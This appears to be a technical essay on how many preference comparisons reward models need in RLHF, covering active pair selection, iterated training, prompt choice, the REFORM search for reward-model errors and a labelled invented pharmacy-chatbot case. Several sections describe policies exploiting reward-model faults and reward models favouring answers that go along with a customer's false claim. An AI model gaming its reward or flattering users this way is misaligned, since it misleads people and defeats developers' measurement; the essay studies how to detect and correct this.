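For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the heads disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral.", where a label would show which answer is right.

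With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. In ordinary RLHF, all the responses came from the starting policy, and the policy was trained only after the reward model was finished. Updating the policy continuously did much better than this even with randomly chosen pairs, so the tenfold reduction in labels comes partly from fresh responses and partly from choosing uncertain pairs. Earlier forms of continuous training tended to collapse after a while, but adding a small positive number to every training signal prevented this.

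The experiment used a reward model in place of people. The model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, supplied the labels for a 9B Gemma policy and also judged the results. The experiment shows that the method learns one labeller's preferences quickly, but not how well it works with thousands of people who disagree.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected this way would match a billion ordinary ones. This extends the curve for ordinary RLHF to 5,000 times the size of the largest dataset they tested, so the projection deserves much less confidence than the tenfold figure.

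### When random selection does as well

Other experiments found smaller savings, or none. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts and compared rules for picking two of the 30 answers. A language model labelled the chosen pair, and the researchers used the pairs collected so far to update the estimates for the next batch. They then trained two models on each finished dataset, a chatbot with DPO and a separate reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points.

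| Rule for picking the pair | Chatbot, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| A likely best answer and a likely worst one | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A 32B model's answer and a 0.6B model's, with no labelling | 13.7 | 10.0 |

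The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points for chatbots and 2 points for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was no better than choosing at random for reward models, and worse for chatbots. Looking for pairs with a large gap in quality worked much better. Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset.

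If every comparison is between the same two models, always preferring the larger model's answer requires no labels. This produced the best chatbot but by far the worst reward model. A chatbot can improve by moving towards good answers and away from bad ones, but a reward model has to score many kinds of answers, and two models provide too little variety.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection during DPO training of models with 1.7B to 7B parameters. The method picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. Each training cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection. Active selection showed a clear benefit in only one setting, where some runs of a 2B Gemma model collapsed with random pairs but none did with selected ones.

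This result is compatible with Google DeepMind's. Oh and colleagues' random pairs already came from the current policy, so both of their methods benefited from fresh responses. Oh and colleagues also used no separate reward model and didn't measure disagreement between heads. The best rule for choosing pairs may also depend on the labeling budget. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that an information-based rule worked best when labels were scarce, and a different ranking method did when they were almost unlimited.

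A more basic weakness of selection by disagreement is that, as with the ensembles in the previous section, the models can agree because they share a mistake. If all 100 heads give a long wrong answer a 90% chance of beating a short correct one, the variance is zero and the algorithm never selects that pair for labelling. Asghari and colleagues' heads all read the internal state of one shared network, so they will probably miss whatever that network represents badly. A developer who selects by disagreement should therefore also label some random pairs and some that people have written to test particular behaviours.

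### Why fresh answers go out of date

Fresh answers help because they contain the behaviours that training has made common. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers ends with an unnecessary warning. Among 10,000 pairs of its answers, about 20 will have a warning in only one answer. If optimisation raises the share of answers with a warning to half, about 500 of 1,000 fresh pairs will differ in this way.

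The advantage doesn't last. If later training raises the share to 99%, only 2% of fresh pairs will contain the contrast, and labels on the rest won't show whether the warnings help. The newest policy's answers can therefore lack the alternative that a reward model needs, so it makes sense to keep the older comparisons.

An experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) supports this. The experiment had four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a 7B gold reward model labelled the pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. Training the reward model on all the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. The combined dataset was four times as large by the end, which may explain part of the advantage.

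Gains became smaller after three rounds, and every method tested still showed some overoptimisation after four. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 or 160 million, so larger models may need a different number of rounds.

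Some researchers try to update a reward model without new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts it to the current policy's responses during training, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses only the original comparisons to correct for the change in the policy. These methods can make better use of the old labels, but they can't show what people think of a kind of answer that no labeller has seen.

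Programming shows how much the source of the answers can matter. CodeScaler, the reward model for code by Zhu and colleagues, learned from a policy's own training attempts, which ranged from poor early ones to good late ones. The researchers trained an 8B model with this and several other rewards and measured how many problems it solved:

| Reward used in training | Problems solved, average of four tests |
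|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 25.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3 8B | 29.3% |
| AceCodeRM, an earlier reward model for code | 33.2% |
| Running the tests | 37.0% |
| CodeScaler | 38.6% |

CodeScaler also had labels from verified tests, and its training gave no credit to code with syntax errors, so the source of the answers explains only part of the difference.

### More prompts before more answers

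A developer can enlarge a dataset by adding prompts or by adding answers to the prompts it already has. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested both with about 11,000 mathematics questions. One series used all the questions and increased the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. The other kept 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions from an eighth of the total to all of them. Both series start with about 55,000 solutions, so they can be compared directly.

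When datasets were the same size, reward models trained on more questions consistently chose better solutions, and their lead was larger with best-of-64 than with best-of-4. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost in proportion to the number of questions. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same holds for matters of taste. But it suggests that 10,000 pairs on 10,000 questions are usually better than 10,000 pairs on 1,000.

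More prompts don't help if they are the wrong ones. In a 2024 comparison of four preference datasets, Shen and colleagues found that SafeRLHF was best for safety at every size, and that 10,000 of its pairs did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Adding data sometimes lowered a reward model's score on tasks unlike those in the dataset. Keeping only pairs whose answers differed greatly in meaning helped a 350M-parameter model but made little difference to models with 1B parameters or more.

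The unlabeled prompts used in reinforcement learning also matter. At ByteDance, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added five million prompts to an existing million and got no improvement. Their reward model, which compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer, rated the policy's answer better for about 90% of the new prompts. The researchers read high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the reference and exploited faults in the reward.

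They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, and performance improved. Keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results. For their larger model, with about 150B parameters, the selection raised the average test score from 34.0 to 35.1. Combined with training on mathematics and programming first, it raised the human evaluation score from 64.4 to 67.6.

ByteDance avoided the prompts with suspiciously high scores. A developer with money for more labels could instead have people compare the policy's answers with the reference answers on those prompts, because the reward model is probably wrong about many of them.

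### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

The most direct way to find such mistakes is to write answers that provoke them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, automated this in a method called REFORM:

1. Train a reward model, then select the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential.
2. For each selected prompt, have a policy trained on the preferences write a new good answer. At each word or part of a word, take the five likeliest continuations and favour the one that the reward model scores lowest.
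3. Have a policy trained on reversed preferences write a new bad answer in the same way, but favour the continuation with the highest score.
4. Keep the good answers that score below the original rejected answer and the bad ones that score above the original preferred answer.
5. Add these to the dataset with the correct labels and train a new reward model from scratch.

One of the bad answers was a heavily misspelled explanation of how to steal personal data. It scored 6.0, while the dataset's preferred answer scored 3.4.

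On HH-RLHF, the search added 4,253 pairs to the original 42,537. The researchers tested the new reward model on answers that another language model had altered by padding them, repeating or misspelling harmful words, or putting those words in capitals. It performed better on average, but slightly worse on the answers with capitals. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7%, and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second dataset. With 512 test pairs, chance could explain both differences.

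The reward model had to be retrained on the old and new pairs together. When the researchers instead took the finished model for the second dataset and trained it further on only the new pairs, its accuracy dropped to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

REFORM assumes that a policy trained on the preferences writes good answers and one trained on the reversed preferences writes bad ones. If the original labels favour flattery, the "good" answers will flatter, and the search will mislabel them. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label what the search finds. They also warn that it can't find every failure, because there are too many possible answers.

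### A test for when to stop

The following test shows when to stop buying comparisons for a particular use, which none of the methods above does. It takes some work, but mostly requires computation and a few thousand test labels that a developer needs anyway.

1. **List the behaviours that matter.** Include rare ones, such as how the chatbot responds to someone in danger. Complaints, logs and a search like REFORM's can add to the list.
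2. **Hold out a test set for each behaviour.** With 400 pairs, the standard error is at most 2.5 points. Repeated labelling is worthwhile here.
3. **Plot accuracy against the logarithm of the dataset's size.** Train on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the pairs, and draw a separate curve for each behaviour.
4. **Train several seeds.** Measure how often two of the resulting reward models choose different answers. If possible, include a second base model.
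5. **Optimise beyond the intended strength.** If the product will use best-of-16, try best-of-64 and best-of-256 as well.
6. **Have people judge the results.** They should compare optimised answers with ordinary ones without knowing which is which.

For the third step, Shen and colleagues recommend training on 10% to 25% of the dataset and reporting how much the full dataset improves the result. In their experiments, the dataset that benefited most from doubling gained 2.4% to 4.7% in accuracy each time, depending on the model. A developer should also plot the loss, because accuracy can hide problems. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, reward models kept 79% to 95% of their accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

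The last two steps are meant to catch blind spots that all the seeds share. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a weak reward model preferred some trained policies' answers more than 90% of the time, although the policies' accuracy on standard tests had fallen by more than 10%. People reading the answers would probably have noticed the decline.

Optimised answers can also reveal behaviours that nobody put on the list. A simple check is to count which words and formats have become more common since optimisation began. This would have picked out goblins, goodbyes and bulleted lists even if nobody had suspected them.

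### An invented example

Suppose a pharmacy chain has collected 10,000 comparisons for a chatbot that answers customers' questions. This example and its figures are invented. The company plans to use best-of-16. It has 2,000 ordinary test pairs and 400 test pairs for each of four behaviours, and it trains five reward models on the full dataset with different seeds. The table shows accuracy in percent.

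| Test pairs | 1,250 training pairs | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | Disagreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 75.2 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 11% |
| Correct facts about medicines | 71 | 75 | 78 | 79 | 14% |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 88 | 91 | 93 | 94 | 4% |
| Answering harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill head lice | 77 | 81 | 83 | 84 | 12% |
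| Correcting a customer's mistake | 48 | 46 | 43 | 41 | 8% |

The score for ordinary questions has levelled off. The last doubling added 0.3 points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.9. Another 10,000 pairs of the same kind would cost $5,000 at 50 cents each and would probably add very little.

The last row covers questions that contain a mistake, such as when a customer writes that antibiotics cure flu and asks which one to take. The reward model usually prefers an answer that goes along with the mistake. Its accuracy on these pairs is 41% (95% interval 36% to 46%), which is worse than guessing, and seems to fall with more data. The five models rarely disagree about these pairs, so choosing pairs by disagreement would lead the company to buy more comparisons about ordinary questions instead.

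The company then has people compare the answers that best-of-N selects with single answers from the same chatbot, using 200 prompts of each kind. The table shows how often people preferred the selected answer.

| N | Ordinary questions | Questions that contain a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66% | 44% |
| 64 | 69% | 36% |
| 256 | 68% | 29% |

At the intended strength, the 44% could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 37% to 51%. At N = 256, selection clearly makes these answers worse. Testing beyond the intended strength revealed a fault that the company might otherwise have dismissed as noise.

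### Which 500 comparisons to buy next

To find the cause, the company searches its training data for customers' mistakes. Only 60 of the 10,000 pairs contain one. In 45 of those, both answers correct the mistake or both go along with it, so the label doesn't indicate whether correcting it is better. In the other 15 pairs, the answer that went along with the customer won 10 times, often because it was also friendlier.

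Buying 500 more random pairs would add less than one useful comparison on average. For the same $250, plus the work of writing them, the company can have people label 500 pairs written for the purpose. It should buy these:

| Customer's claim | Answers to compare | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | A correction and an agreement, equally long and friendly | 200 | Measures the value of the correction itself |
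| False | A blunt correction and a friendly agreement | 100 | Separates correctness from tone |
| True | A confirmation and a needless correction | 100 | Keeps the model from learning to contradict everyone |
| False | The answer chosen by best-of-256 and a sound answer | 100 | Covers the answers that optimisation favours |

Each pair should have its own prompt. The prompts should cover many medicines and ways of phrasing a mistake, and none should come from the test set. The annotators need access to reliable medical information, or they may share the customer's mistake.

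A rough calculation suggests that the first 200 pairs could reverse the preference. It treats going along with a mistake as a single feature and ignores tone. Annotators preferred agreement in 10 of the existing 15 pairs, so the feature's weight is log(10/5), or +0.69. If they prefer the correction in 160 of the 200 new pairs, the totals become 50 pairs for agreement and 165 against, and the weight becomes log(50/165), or −1.19. Its standard error falls from 0.55 to 0.16. A real reward model has many more features, so the company still has to measure the result.

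The company should retrain on all 10,500 pairs and repeat every test, since improving the result in one row can worsen another. For example, a reward model that has learned to favor corrections might start to score lectures above answers to questions about head lice. Suppose the company decided in advance to require 85% on customers' mistakes, no significant loss elsewhere, and selected answers that people prefer up to N = 64. If the new reward model meets all three conditions, the company can stop buying comparisons for this product.

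If accuracy on mistakes rises only to 65%, the company should buy more pairs of the same four kinds and plot the results against the number of relevant pairs instead of the total. If accuracy stays near 50%, the next step depends on whether the annotators agree. If they agree but the reward model still can't learn the difference, the model probably needs a better base model or a way to look up facts. If they disagree, the company has to decide how its chatbot should treat a customer who is wrong, and add that to the guidelines before buying more labels.
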